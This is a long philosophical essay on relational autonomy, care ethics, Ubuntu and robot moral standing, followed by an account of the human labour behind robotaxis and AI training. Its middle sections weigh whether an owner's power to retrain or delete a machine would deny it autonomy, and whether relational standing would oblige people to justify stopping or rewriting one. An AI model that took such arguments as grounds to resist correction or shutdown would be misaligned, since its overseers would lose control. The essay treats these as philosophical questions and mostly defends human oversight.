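Part of this disagreement arises because Westlund and the proceduralists mostly assess particular choices and commitments, while Oshana assesses a whole life. The wife who has her own reasons but no way to leave may have made a choice that is her own and still have little control over her life. Mackenzie's dimensions allow both judgments. They don't settle whether Christman or Westlund is right about the wife who can only repeat her husband's reasons, because Christman and Westlund disagree about the same choice. Westlund's verdict seems better, since it is hard to see how a woman governs herself if every reason she has for her conduct comes from someone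 else.

Martin doubts that existing theories cover every way in which oppression damages autonomy. She discusses Susan Bordo's interpretation of anorexia, on which some young women starve themselves partly to gain self-control and freedom, which their culture treats as masculine. They don't want to be subordinate, and nobody is coercing them, but their way of pursuing autonomy leaves them weaker. A theorist who looks only for damaged reasoning may miss how the culture shaped their attempt, while one who says they have simply absorbed sexist norms may miss that they were also rebelling against those norms.

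### Khader's objection

Khader judges definitions of autonomy by what people use them to do. One important use is to limit paternalism, which means overriding someone's decisions for her own good. The usual principled objection to paternalistic coercion is that it violates the person's autonomy. But if good social conditions are part of autonomy, oppressed people have less of it simply because they are oppressed, so the objection protects them less than it protects the people who dominate them. An official could even claim to increase a woman's autonomy by forcing new opportunities on her.

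Khader borrows an example from the philosopher Uma Narayan about women who veil partly because they depend on income from a shrine, which attracts money because of their visible purity. A reformer who thinks the women have too few options to be autonomous might close the shrine and leave them poorer. The women know what the shrine does for them, but under the reformer's theory their objections count for less. Khader also quotes a 2018 collection on autonomy, whose editors report that some people infer from relational theories that women's "bad" choices don't deserve respect.

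Oshana concedes that strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes necessary to protect a competent person's autonomy from her own conduct. But she replies that social conditions, not philosophers' definitions, diminish people's autonomy. Khader answers that philosophers have some choice among reasonable definitions and should consider what would happen if people adopted each one.

Stoljar replies that women need the freedom not to follow oppressive norms, and that nobody has to make them use it. The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't always rule out coercion, because some opportunities depend on everyone's compliance. Khader's example is the opportunity to avoid rubella, which governments can best secure through compulsory vaccination. Clare Chambers has similarly argued for banning breast implants, so that women have the opportunity to live without being expected to have large breasts.

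Mackenzie's reply is the most promising. Suppose a society fails to recognize a woman as someone who can run her own life, and this impairs her capacities. Mackenzie thinks the right response is to reform the society and support the woman, and that the impairment doesn't give others permission to override her. Khader objects that constitutive accounts remove a reason against coercion, and that offering a better alternative doesn't restore it. She argues that separating the dimensions of autonomy helps only if self-governance takes priority over opportunity. But then self-governance looks like the core of autonomy, and it is unclear why opportunities should count as part of autonomy at all. Khader imagines a girl whom sexism has kept out of an advanced mathematics class, and who ends up in it because she got the room number wrong. If opportunities are part of autonomy, the girl exercised her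 autonomy by making this mistake.

Mackenzie can give self-governance priority when the question is whether to override someone. Khader would call this ad hoc, but doctors already do something like it. They ask whether a patient understands her treatment and can weigh it against her values, and a poor patient's refusal counts as much as a rich one's. This answers the worry about coercion. It leaves Khader's other question open, because the word "opportunity" already describes what the poor patient lacks. Oshana can't answer the worry about coercion this way so easily, because she makes control over one's circumstances necessary for autonomy.

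### Support and interference

Relational theorists want people to have more than non-interference. Mackenzie writes that the opportunities autonomy requires depend on "substantial support by other persons and by state agencies". She also counts freedom from coercion, manipulation, exploitation and violence among the conditions for autonomy, so she keeps Berlin's negative liberty and adds to it.

Khader holds a similar view for a different reason. She agrees with feminists who say that some liberals' "fetishization of noninterference" has protected men's interests at women's expense. She still opposes most coercion of oppressed people, because it tends to make their lives worse and ignores what they know about their own situation.

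Interfering with someone is also different from harming her autonomy. Benson describes a physician who treats his excitable, imaginative wife as though she were mentally unstable. Because she trusts him and the medical establishment behind him, she loses confidence in herself, although her reasoning is intact. He undermines her self-government without having to block anything she tries to do. The flatmate who keeps a woman's phone at her request does block her, but doesn't weaken her self-government.

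Under these theories, it is good to help a person in ways that build or protect her ability to govern herself and wrong to control her in ways that weaken it, so they give no general reason to intervene more in anyone's life. Anyone who extends them to machines, as Moffat does, needs to distinguish help from control in the same way.

### What would have to be true of a machine?

Theories of relational autonomy already apply to people whose lives machines affect. For one of these theories to apply literally to a machine, the machine would have to do much more than depend on people. The causal claim is about relationships that support self-government. Someone who empties a robot vacuum's bin keeps it running but doesn't help it work out what it values.

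Christman's account would apply to a machine only if the machine had desires of its own, could reflect on how it got them, and could reject them in judgment or in feeling. A program's printed complaint about its training would count as rejection only if it expressed such a judgment or feeling. Meyers's account would also require the machine to have something like shame, pride and self-respect, and Keller's model assumes the same capacities.

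Westlund's test requires commitments that really guide action. A language model, a program that generates text, can give reasons for what it does and revise them when someone objects, which makes her test look easier for it to pass. But if it would defend the opposite action just as fluently, its explanations are no evidence that it has such commitments. A model trained to put its user's wishes first, and to justify everything by them, would fail for the same reason as the wife who can only repeat her husband's reasons.

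On Mackenzie's account, the machine would have to meet all these requirements and also regard itself as entitled to direct its own existence. Her idea of self-authorization rests on a view of persons as moral equals whom others ought to respect.

Oshana's conditions create a different difficulty for anyone who wants to use relational autonomy to justify human control. To be autonomous, a machine would need competence, values it had set for itself, and real power over the important affairs of its existence. On Oshana's account, an owner's power to retrain or delete the machine at will would prevent it from being autonomous even if it had the competence and the values, for much the same reason that the contented slave is not autonomous.

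## Does moral significance lie in relations rather than individuals?

Moffat could accept that no machine governs itself in the way relational theories require of people. His ethics rests on a broader idea, that moral significance lies in relations rather than in individuals. People use that slogan to make at least three different claims. Suppose a care home replaces its night nurse with sensors that miss no more falls than she did.

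- *A claim about method:* to see what is wrong with an arrangement, look at the relations in it. An inspector who tested only the sensors would find nothing wrong. If she asked who used to talk to whom at night, she might learn that nobody now notices when a resident has been crying.
- *A claim about value:* some relations matter in themselves. The residents have lost something good in losing the nurse's company, even if their health stays the same.
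- *A claim about status:* a being's moral standing comes from how others relate to it. On the crudest version, a resident matters because her nurse and her family care about her, so a resident whom nobody visits matters less.

Someone can accept the claim about method and reject the other two. A utilitarian who thinks that only suffering is bad might still study relations, because much suffering arises in them. Sedlakova (2026), in *What ethical AI and robots could mean*, mostly defends the claim about method. She would begin by asking what psychotherapy requires, such as trust, honesty and responsibility, and whether a therapy chatbot supports or hinders it, rather than whether the chatbot has empathy.

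Supporters of human oversight need the claim about method. They have to show that a machine can pass its own tests and still harm people by changing who can question or correct a decision. They must also assume that such harm matters, as it does under nearly every moral theory. The claim about value gives them an extra reason to keep a person involved where a machine would do the job equally well. That reason is strong in a care home but weak in a warehouse. They don't need the claim about status, which could work against them, because if a machine's relations gave it moral standing, people might need to justify stopping or rewriting it.

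### Care ethics

Care ethics starts from dependence and the work of meeting other people's needs. It began with the psychologist Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982). Her colleague Lawrence Kohlberg had ranked people's moral maturity by how far they reasoned from universal principles. One question he used was whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug he can't afford when his wife will die without it. Jake, aged eleven, said yes, because a life is worth more than property. Amy, also eleven, wanted neither the theft nor the death. She pointed out that if Heinz went to prison, his wife might fall ill again with nobody to help her, and thought he should find another way to get the money.

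Amy scored below Jake on Kohlberg's scale, but Gilligan thought Amy had seen a different problem, which was how to meet the wife's need without breaking relationships the wife would go on depending on. This supports the claim about method, because Amy noticed a consequence that Jake's comparison of life and property left out. Gilligan associated this way of reasoning with women. A meta-analysis by Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde in 2000 found only small differences between the sexes, but Amy's point about prison is a good one regardless of who makes it.

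Nel Noddings made the caring relation the basis of ethics in *Caring* (1984). In her account, the carer attends closely to another person and puts her energy into that person's projects. The relation is complete only when the other person receives the care and responds to it. On this view, a father who spends an evening helping his son with homework hasn't fully succeeded if the boy experiences the help as nagging.

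In *The Ethics of Care* (2006), Virginia Held treats care as both a practice and a value. The practice is work that people can do well or badly, and the value gives them a standard for judging it, so a nurse who washes a patient efficiently but with contempt is failing at care. Held would keep justice alongside care, with courts applying rights and rules in a society whose members already care enough about one another to respect those rights.

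The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay drew partly on her life with her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities, in writing *Love's Labor* (1999). Political philosophers often imagine society as a bargain between independent adults who cooperate for mutual benefit. Sesha could not take part in such a bargain, and the women who looked after her would do badly in it, because someone who has to put another person's needs first can't press her own interests as hard as others can. Kittay concludes that a just society owes support to carers as well as to the people they care for. She also thinks that Sesha has a claim on others because she, like every person, is some mother's child, and that this claim doesn't depend on her intelligence.

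The broadest definition of care comes from Berenice Fisher and Joan Tronto, who in 1990 described it as everything people do "to maintain, continue, and repair our 'world'" so that they can live in it as well as possible. This world includes bodies, selves and the environment. Under this definition, the technician who updates a hospital's delivery robot at night may be doing care work, just as the nurse is. Held objected that the definition takes in most economic activity, including house-building. It is too broad to separate caring jobs from other jobs, but it suits the study of machines because it brings maintenance into moral consideration. Because the definition also includes a purpose, repairing a machine counts as care only if the repair helps people live well. A system's need for upkeep therefore doesn't show that anyone ought to keep it going.

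### Birhane's ethics for algorithms

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane applied relational ethics to software that sorts people and makes predictions about them. In her doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021), she argues against the idea that a programmer can describe society from a neutral position and then remove any bias for good. She draws on Black feminist thought, especially the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's distinction between knowledge from books and wisdom from living under oppression. She also draws on enactive cognitive science, which studies thinking as something that living bodies do together with their surroundings and with one another.

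Birhane calls bias, fairness and justice moving targets. For example, an employer who once thought it sensible to reject applicants with career gaps may later realise that this rule penalises mothers. If a programmer had built the rule into hiring software as "fair", the software would keep penalising them. Birhane therefore wants definitions of fairness to always stay partly open to revision. This gives some support to continuing human involvement, since somebody has to notice when a standard is out of date.

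She insists that this is "not a call to relativism". She is right that people can revise a standard because they have learned something, not just because fashions change. But her view then requires at least one standard that stays fixed while others change. This seems to be her rule that any solution should begin with the people a system affects most.

Birhane defends that rule on the grounds that marginalised people suffer most of the harm and are better placed to recognise it. She cites a study that found object-detection systems less accurate at spotting pedestrians with dark skin. An engineer who has never had trouble being detected by a machine may not think to test for this. Starting with the people most affected also changes which questions come first. Engineers often ask whether their data represent everyone equally, while Birhane would first ask what the product is for and who benefits.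 When technology companies faced complaints about biased facial recognition, some considered only representation and put more kinds of people under surveillance.

Birhane's claim about knowledge has limits, some of which she acknowledges. Some harms are invisible to both designers and communities. If a program discards a woman's job application before any employer reads it, she may know only that nobody replied. She can describe what unemployment is like, but finding out why the program rejected her requires access to it. Birhane's own work shows the value of such access. After she and her colleagues audited Tiny Images, a large collection of labelled pictures that researchers used to train vision systems, its curators withdrew it.

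Birhane also asks researchers to put understanding before prediction. If a model predicts that pupils from one district will leave school early, its users can turn those pupils away from demanding courses or find out why so many leave. Both responses draw on the same pattern in the data, but only finding out why pupils leave could help change that pattern.

### How disabled Australians judge automated decisions

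The Australian researchers Scully, van Toorn and Gendera (2025) followed something like Birhane's rule in *Automating Misrecognition* by asking disabled people what they thought of automated decisions. They ran four discussion groups of six disabled people each, two groups of six people without disabilities, and two small groups of experts. Each group discussed one or more fictional cases for about ninety minutes. The cases were about surveillance of an elderly person with dementia, a computerised test of eligibility for disability support, software that evaluates job applicants, and an automated assessment of whether a child needed protection. A facilitator changed details of the cases to find out what changed participants' minds.

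All four groups of disabled people talked about not being recognised for who they are, which hardly came up in the other groups. Participants said that diagnostic categories do not capture how differently people live with the same impairment. One woman found that none of the questions in an automated assessment fitted her. Participants also said that assessors and systems take no account of what disabled people know about their own bodies. Several wanted another human being to acknowledge them as a particular person, and doubted that a computer could.

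Most participants, disabled or not, preferred a mixture of people and machines. But some disabled participants wanted no human involved in the decision. One, Susan, said that people who need support don't get it because a worker at Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, doesn't like them. Another hoped that a computer wouldn't judge people by their appearance or voice. Scully and colleagues suspect that these views reflect bad experiences with services designed for the majority. They conclude that a human in the loop can prevent some failures of recognition while causing others.

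We can't tell from 24 people discussing invented cases how common either opinion is among disabled Australians, but their discussions do show that people who care about recognition can disagree about whether a human should decide. Scully and van Toorn also worked on *This robot is dictating her next steps in life*, in which disabled people judged automated systems mainly by their effects on self-determination, caring relationships and the recognition of identity, and by the political and economic motives for automating. These participants weren't choosing relations over individuals, because they considered self-determination as well as relationships.

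### Ubuntu and kinship with machines

Relational ethics has much older sources than feminist philosophy. Ubuntu, a family of ethical ideas from sub-Saharan Africa, holds that a person becomes a person through other people. The Kenyan philosopher John Mbiti put it as "I am because we are, and since we are, therefore I am." Personhood in this sense is an achievement as well as a fact about human beings, so someone can fail at it by living selfishly.

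The technologist Sabelo Mhlambi applied Ubuntu to AI in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020). According to *Understanding AI and power*, he grounds personhood in community and shared humanity instead of individual autonomy. He thinks the AI industry inherited the opposite view, that reason makes someone a person, and Birhane cites his argument that an industry built on that view reproduces discrimination. If Mhlambi is right, a lender that scores an applicant as an isolated set of data misdescribes her, even if it accurately predicts whether she will repay.

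Thaddeus Metz has turned some of these ideas into a theory of moral status. In his view, people commune when they think of themselves as "we", cooperate, and help each other for the other's sake. *An African Theory of Moral Status* (Metz, 2011) argues that his theory explains three common judgments that other theories handle badly: that animals and humans have the same kind of status in different degrees, that a severely mentally incapacitated human being has a higher status than an animal with identical internal properties, and that a newborn baby has a higher status than a fetus in the middle or late stages of pregnancy. *Defending a Relational Account of Moral Status* (Metz, 2024) ties status to how far a being can commune with others, or others can commune with it. On this account, a baby has a high status because adults can readily include and help her, even though she can't yet do the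 same for them.

Critics doubt that Metz's theory is as relational as it sounds. Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, objects that Metz derives people's status from properties that confer value on them, although he claims to avoid metaphysical foundations. A capacity to commune does look like a property, though an unusual one because it is defined by reference to other beings. Metz thinks that only sentient beings have moral status, but Coates, in *Sentience, communal relations and moral status*, argues that the theory doesn't support this limit. Whether the theory would cover machines without the limit depends on whether anyone can help a machine for its own sake, which is hard to do for something with no welfare.

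In the 2018 essay *Making Kin with the Machines*, Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite write from Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota traditions. They say that no single Indigenous view exists, but their traditions share a circle of relations that already includes animals, land and, for the Lakota, stones. They ask where AI might belong in that circle, so a machine doesn't need to resemble a human to be considered. Arista plays on the Hawaiian word for land, *ʻāina*, and suggests treating these machines as people should treat whatever feeds and supports them. Kite begins with the metals and minerals inside a computer, so good relations with the machine would have to start with how those materials are mined.

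Kinship in this sense brings duties on both sides. It differs from a legal right, which a government can grant to a machine and then forget, and from ownership. The essay also rejects the idea of AI as a slave. Advocates of human oversight can learn from the essay to ask where a machine's materials came from and who lives beside the mine, but it offers little support for the view that people should always be in command.

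### Can relations give a machine moral standing?

Most Western philosophers tie moral standing to a property of the individual. Peter Singer asks whether a being can suffer, and Tom Regan asks whether it is the "subject of a life", with beliefs, desires, memory and feelings. Both tests include many animals but are difficult to apply to software, because nobody can observe its inner life directly.

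The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh proposed in a 2010 paper that we stop demanding certain knowledge of a robot's real features and instead consider its features as people experience them within a particular relation and society (section *Towards a social-relational approach*). According to *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), he was apparently the first to use the term "social-relational" in this debate. The communication scholar David Gunkel, whose 2018 book was the first devoted to robot rights, likewise wants to ask how a machine stands in relation to us before asking what it is. Their joint chapter, *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (2025), criticises the traditional reliance on rationality, sentience and species membership.

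Gunkel's case is partly historical. Powerful people have repeatedly chosen which trait gives someone moral standing and then decided that slaves, women or foreigners lacked it. This is a good reason to distrust whoever applies the test. But someone who bases standing on traits can explain why slave owners were wrong, because slaves could suffer and reason, and their owners denied or ignored it. If standing depends on how a society relates to someone, a relational theorist has more difficulty saying what the owners got wrong, because their society treated slaves as things to be owned.

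Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, says his approach examines the conditions under which people ascribe moral status. It is a plausible account of this, since people do treat a robot with a face differently from a dishwasher. It runs into trouble if it is also meant to settle who has moral status. A doctor who can't tell whether an unresponsive patient feels pain gives an anaesthetic to be safe, and doesn't conclude that his pain depends on how the staff relate to him.

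The most detailed attempt to turn the relational view into policy is RELATE, short for Relational Ethics for Leveled Assessment of Technological Entities. In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) base it on four principles: moral consideration arises from relations, should be proportional to a system's capacity to take part in them, comes in degrees, and must take account of the energy and materials the system uses. They then sort interactions into four tiers.

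| Tier | Typical system | Main obligation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, tool use | Calculator, search engine | Ordinary product safety |
| 1, instrumental relation | Recommendation software that learns a user's tastes | Tell users how it adapts to them |
| 2, affective relation | Chatbot that remembers a user and mirrors her moods | Designers answer for the emotional effects |
| 3, deep relational bond | Companion app sold as a friend or partner | Protect users before changing or removing the companion |

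Replika, a companion app, belongs in the top tier. In February 2023, after an order from the Italian data protection authority, its developer removed the chatbot's romantic and sexual features without warning. Users described grief, and some wrote of suicidal thoughts. On the app's Reddit forum, the share of posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. Under RELATE, the developer would have had to disclose that the app was designed to produce attachment and prepare users for any changes in the chatbot's personality.

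These rules are sensible, but they protect the user, and would be just as sensible if everyone knew that Replika felt nothing. A hospital should likewise prepare a child before taking away a favourite toy. Pasandi and Pasandi don't claim that any current system is conscious. In the top tier, they do recommend precaution for the system's own sake, arguing that it is worse to deny standing to a possibly conscious being than to grant it needlessly. That argument makes consciousness relevant again, though the framework had set it aside. They acknowledge other difficulties, including that the framework might extend moral consideration to any robot vacuum its owner has named, and that there is no validated way to measure which tier an interaction belongs in.

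### From relations to the rejection of robot rights

Relational premises can also lead to the opposite conclusion. In *Robot Rights?*, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) start from people as living bodies who always act within social practices and depend on their tools. A blind person's cane becomes part of how she feels her way along a street. A park bench means something different to a skateboarder than to someone who has to sleep on it. On this view, artefacts get their meaning from the human activity they extend or alter. A robot therefore mediates between people, and granting it rights makes no more sense than granting them to the cane.

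Birhane and van Dijk also reject the suggestion, which they attribute to the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, that people should think of robots as slaves. They object because only a being that could be free can be a slave, and because getting used to the role of slave owner might make people worse. They compare this with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving painful electric shocks to a man who was really an actor. The volunteers suffered real distress, although nobody had wronged the actor. Mistreating a robot could similarly harm the person who does it, even though the robot is not a victim.

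Birhane and van Dijk also object that debates about imaginary robots distract from the harm that companies do now, through biased software, exploited workers and lost privacy. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) makes a similar complaint but doesn't reject all research into machine status. The complaint gives philosophers a reason to change their priorities, but it has no bearing on whether some future machine could have rights.

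Coeckelbergh starts from a similar emphasis on social relations but, as Birhane and van Dijk remark, reaches the opposite conclusion. He holds that people may see a robot as a mere machine or as an intelligent other, and that neither perception is more valid. Birhane and van Dijk disagree because they add the premise that human beings are creatures with lived, embodied experience, which a robot lacks however warmly its owner talks to it. Their conclusion depends on this premise about what kind of being can hold rights. A relational starting point therefore does not settle the status of machines without a further view about which beings can be wronged.

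### Strangers

If moral significance lies in relations, it is unclear what we owe to people we have no relation with. In 1984, Noddings wrote that she had no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because she couldn't complete the caring relation with them without abandoning people she already had to care for. In *Starting at Home* (2002), she gave more weight to "caring about" people at a distance, which can lead someone to support the institutions that let others look after those people.

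Metz has a neater reply, which bases moral status on whether a being *could* commune with others. A hermit whom nobody has ever met therefore has the same status as a popular neighbour, and so does the resident without visitors. The drawback, which Flikschuh identified, is that the hermit now matters because of something that is true of him while he is alone.

A third reply, which fits machines best, is that modern technology constantly creates relations between strangers. A pedestrian has never met the engineers who built the car coming towards her, but their decisions can kill her. An ethics that considered only each machine and its user would miss such relations. This is a good defence of the claim about method, but it stretches "relation" to mean little more than "one person can affect another", and philosophers who start from individuals have always thought it mattered whom an action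 affects.

### Relations that oppress

If relations matter in themselves, then even the relation between a master and his slave, which is often close, seems to count for something, and the slave who runs away destroys it. Feminists raised this objection to care ethics early. Keller reports the worry that an ethics that values only maintaining relationships and responding to need makes every refusal to care a moral failure. Sandra Bartky described how women in love with men can adopt the man's whole view of the world as their own, and a woman who does this may be caring very well by Noddings's standards.

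Victoria Davion replied by adding moral integrity to the values of care. Caring for someone involves supporting his projects, so a carer should avoid relationships with people whose principles she finds abhorrent. Keller points out that this works better for friends and lovers than for families, since nobody chooses her parents. A daughter can still decide how much time and attention to give them. Held would add that domination is already incompatible with care as a value, so an abusive marriage fails by the standards of care itself.

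Some versions of ubuntu put duties to the community before individual rights, which could leave a dissenter with little protection. Metz intends his version to support individual liberty as well, but Oyowe (2013) questions whether it can.

These replies succeed by judging relations by their effects on the people in them. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young did this openly. As Naudts (2024) explains, she held that relationships shape people's opportunities and power, and that social justice consists in promoting each person's self-development and self-determination. A relational theorist can rightly answer that nobody develops or determines herself alone, but the development at stake is still each person's. One can still defend the modest claim that good relations matter in themselves and bad ones don't, but not the claim that moral significance lies in relations rather than individuals.

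That correction matters for oversight because an overseer is also in a relation, and usually has power in it. Susan sees the welfare officer who can overrule a computer's decision as the person most likely to refuse someone support out of dislike. Anyone who proposes human oversight of a machine has to say what the overseer may do to the people the machine assesses, and what those people can do if the overseer treats them unfairly.

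## How much human work keeps an autonomous system running?

Moffat claims that people must constantly monitor, modify and update any autonomous system, but he gives no figures. Robotaxis are a good test of the claim because companies market them as driverless and politicians have pressed those companies to describe their staff.

The work falls into three kinds. Someone who charges a robotaxi overnight is doing upkeep. Someone who answers the car's request for help with a blocked lane is giving it advice. Someone who can stop or overrule the car has authority over it. One worker may have all three roles, but a machine can also need much upkeep and advice from people who have no power to stop it.

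### How a Waymo car gets advice

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, calls its advice service Remote Assistance. It described the service in February 2026, after Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies about their remote staff. His office published the replies in one file, which opens with a letter from a self-driving truck company, Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). According to Waymo's letter in the same file, an exchange goes like this:

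1. The car's software meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently carry on.
2. Waymo's system matches the request with a free agent whom the company has certified for that type of question. About half the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines.
3. The agent reviews the scene and enters an answer. An easy request might be to check whether the car is clean, and a harder one to suggest a path around an obstacle.
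4. Meanwhile the software keeps control of the car and goes on making decisions. Waymo says that it resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.
5. If advice does arrive in time, the software checks it against current conditions and can follow, delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car put off taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.
6. The agent goes back to the pool and waits for a request from another car.

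All this usually takes a few seconds. Agents don't watch the cars between requests, so they can't catch a mistake that the software hasn't detected.

A senior group, the Event Response Team, works only in the United States. Its members respond to collisions, talk to riders and the police, and arrange towing. They also have a tool to move a stopped car off a fast road at two miles an hour, but Waymo says nobody had used it outside training.

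Waymo describes its agents' role as advice rather than control. That fits most of these exchanges, but an agent can also keep a car stopped, intentionally or not, until she answers its request. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in January that its cars sometimes request confirmation at unlit traffic lights and wait until an agent replies. Some blocked San Francisco intersections this way during a power cut.

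Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, thinks the word "assistance" hides a responsibility. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, he argues that software confident enough to act would not need to ask for help, so the answer must affect what the car does, and the person giving it must take due care. Waymo says its cars also ask when they are confident. Koopman replies that such a request is a waste of time if no answer could have changed the car's behaviour. He is right that people must take due care when their answers do change it, but someone would have to count those answers to find out how common they are.

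### Seventy agents and three thousand cars

The best public figures come from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time, including the Event Response Team, and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Those vehicles drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty day and night work 11,760 hours a week between them, which gives three ratios:

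- 3,000 vehicles ÷ 70 agents = about 43 vehicles per agent
- 4,000,000 miles ÷ 11,760 hours = about 340 miles per agent-hour
- 400,000 rides ÷ 11,760 hours = about 34 rides per agent-hour

At 34 rides an hour, an agent has less than two minutes for each ride, even without pauses. That is too little time for workers in the Philippines to be secretly driving the cars, as some suspect.

The staffing figures don't show how often the cars ask for help, because the same staffing is consistent with very different rates. An agent who handled a request every 30 seconds would handle 120 an hour, or roughly one for every three miles of driving. If agents spend most of their shifts waiting, the true rate could be one request in a hundred miles.

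The figure of 43 vehicles per agent also depends on which cars and agents are counted. It includes cars that are parked or charging. If Waymo's cars average 20 miles an hour when they are out, about 1,200 are on the road at a typical moment, or 17 per agent on duty. The figure also leaves out agents who are off shift. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock would take about 300 employees working 40 hours a week, or one for every ten cars in the fleet.

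Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles and was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week. It also reports about two million driverless miles a week, half of Waymo's own February figure, which is hard to reconcile with a larger fleet. It gives no new count of agents. If there were still 70 on duty, each would cover 57 vehicles, but Waymo may well have hired more. Rides are probably a better measure of useful output than miles, because *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found from California data that Waymo drives nearly half its miles without a passenger.

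The largest omission is everyone who isn't a remote agent. Waymo's letter describes the agents as a relatively small part of the staff supporting the fleet, which also includes mechanics, electricians, security guards, facilities managers, professional drivers who test the technology, and "service specialists" who get the cars ready for passengers. Waymo doesn't give the number of these other workers.

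### What seven companies would not disclose

Senator Edward J. Markey's staff analysed the replies in a March 2026 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Their main finding was that all seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) refused to say how often people intervene to help their vehicles. Markey had asked for the number of assistance sessions per mile or per trip, and for the proportion that changed the vehicle's driving plan. That proportion would do much to settle the disagreement between Waymo and Koopman.

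Waymo has detailed figures on requests by city and time of day, but said that publishing them would reveal trade secrets. It also argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its software performs, since the software resolves most of them alone. May Mobility objected that companies measure these things differently, so comparisons could mislead. That objection doesn't justify withholding the numbers, because companies could publish their definitions with them.

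Markey's office argues that frequent human help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. It might not undermine their claim to Level 4 under the SAE standard, because a car can get advice often and still be able to reach safety without it. The companies' silence about how often their cars get help isn't evidence that the rate is high or low.

Of the seven companies, only Waymo had remote agents overseas, and it requires them to hold a local driving licence rather than an American one. France is stricter. According to a French transport ministry document (DGITM, 2024), only an authorised person with a licence for that category of vehicle may intervene remotely. All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's staff doubt this because a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it wrong information.

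Tesla was the only one of the seven to say that its staff may drive a car remotely. It described this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position, at no more than ten miles an hour.

### Where the driver's work went

Besides driving, a taxi driver cleans the cab, refuels it, answers questions, takes the fare, helps passengers with disabilities and deals with the police after a crash. *Shifting, Not Shrinking?* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2023) traces what happens to these tasks when software does the driving. It draws on 11 rides in a public robotaxi service, interviews with 13 specialists and two earlier studies of taxi and Uber drivers.

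Research on driverless taxis found that an app takes the fare, while a service technician cleans and refuels the car, starts its software and downloads its data. A "tele-assistant" answers riders' questions and responds to the car's requests. A field support agent, often a former safety driver, goes out to deal with flat tyres and crashes. Mechanics maintain the sensors and computers as well as the brakes. Helping passengers inside the car was the hardest task to reassign. Some companies were developing automatic ramps and wheelchair restraints, but one specialist said that very little technology replaces "the people helping people part".

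The same researchers published a fuller study three years later, *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2026). They conclude that automating the driving regroups tasks across the whole taxi service, and they name three patterns of change: distributing, consolidating and scaffolding. The driver's former duties are now divided among a technician, a tele-assistant and a field agent, which looks like a case of distributing.

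*Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) compares the modelled costs of robotaxi and taxi services. Switching to robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%, according to George Washington University's *Rethinking the Road* (2024), which summarises the study. A robotaxi service would therefore still need roughly a quarter to two-fifths as many frontline workers as a taxi service. Labour remains a significant cost in the model, partly because the new jobs pay more, though Kaplan's dissertation, *AI Behind the Wheel*, reports that robotaxis still cost less to run than taxis. These are modelled results, but they cover much more of the work than a count of remote agents does.

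Depot workers rarely appear in the debate about remote drivers. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed an anonymous contract worker who was employed at Waymo's San Francisco depots in July 2026. The worker was an "L1" in what they called a very hierarchical system of job levels. They mainly managed zones of a parking lot, but also found human faeces, and worse, in the cars. Reist's outlet is openly hostile to Waymo, and one worker can't speak for every depot. But the trade press describes the same cleaning work, and King (2026), in *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, points out that no driver is there to deter passengers from making the mess. Removing the driver seems to have created some of the depot staff's work.

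Delivery robots can need human help during a delivery. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) reports fieldwork in which helpers on the street used phones and handheld controllers to adjust the robots' routes and speed and fix faults. The helpers wore casual clothes and face masks that let them blend into the crowd. The study calls this arrangement "staged autonomy". Shop staff also had more to do, and one said, "I'm alone at the counter and can't keep up." Staff had once coordinated deliveries with human riders, but now the delivery platform timed their preparation and sent repeated alerts when they fell behind.

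Unlike people who service a robot vacuum between cleanings, the street helpers step in during the task, which undercuts the claim that the robot is autonomous.

### Labellers, moderators and miners

Much of the human work on language models happens before anyone uses them. Workers label examples and filter out violent or abusive text. Others compare a model's answers and mark the better one, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like those the workers preferred. Sims, in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines*, reports that OpenAI relied on such workers around the world to train the model behind ChatGPT, often for as little as $15 an hour without benefits.

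Once training is over, the model can answer a question without any of these people. It then depends on their past work, as the swimmer depends on the father who taught her. The developer needs them again when it wants more examples to train a new version.

*Compulsory Autonomy in AI* treats dependence on human labour as intrinsic to AI and cites reporting on content moderation and on this kind of training. It calls for companies to disclose the labour and for better labour standards. Both proposals are reasonable even if the dependence is temporary, because people who label abusive text deserve decent conditions however long the work lasts. The claim that AI will always depend on human labour is harder to support. Since 2022, developers have replaced some human ratings with ratings from another model, although people still write the principles that model applies.

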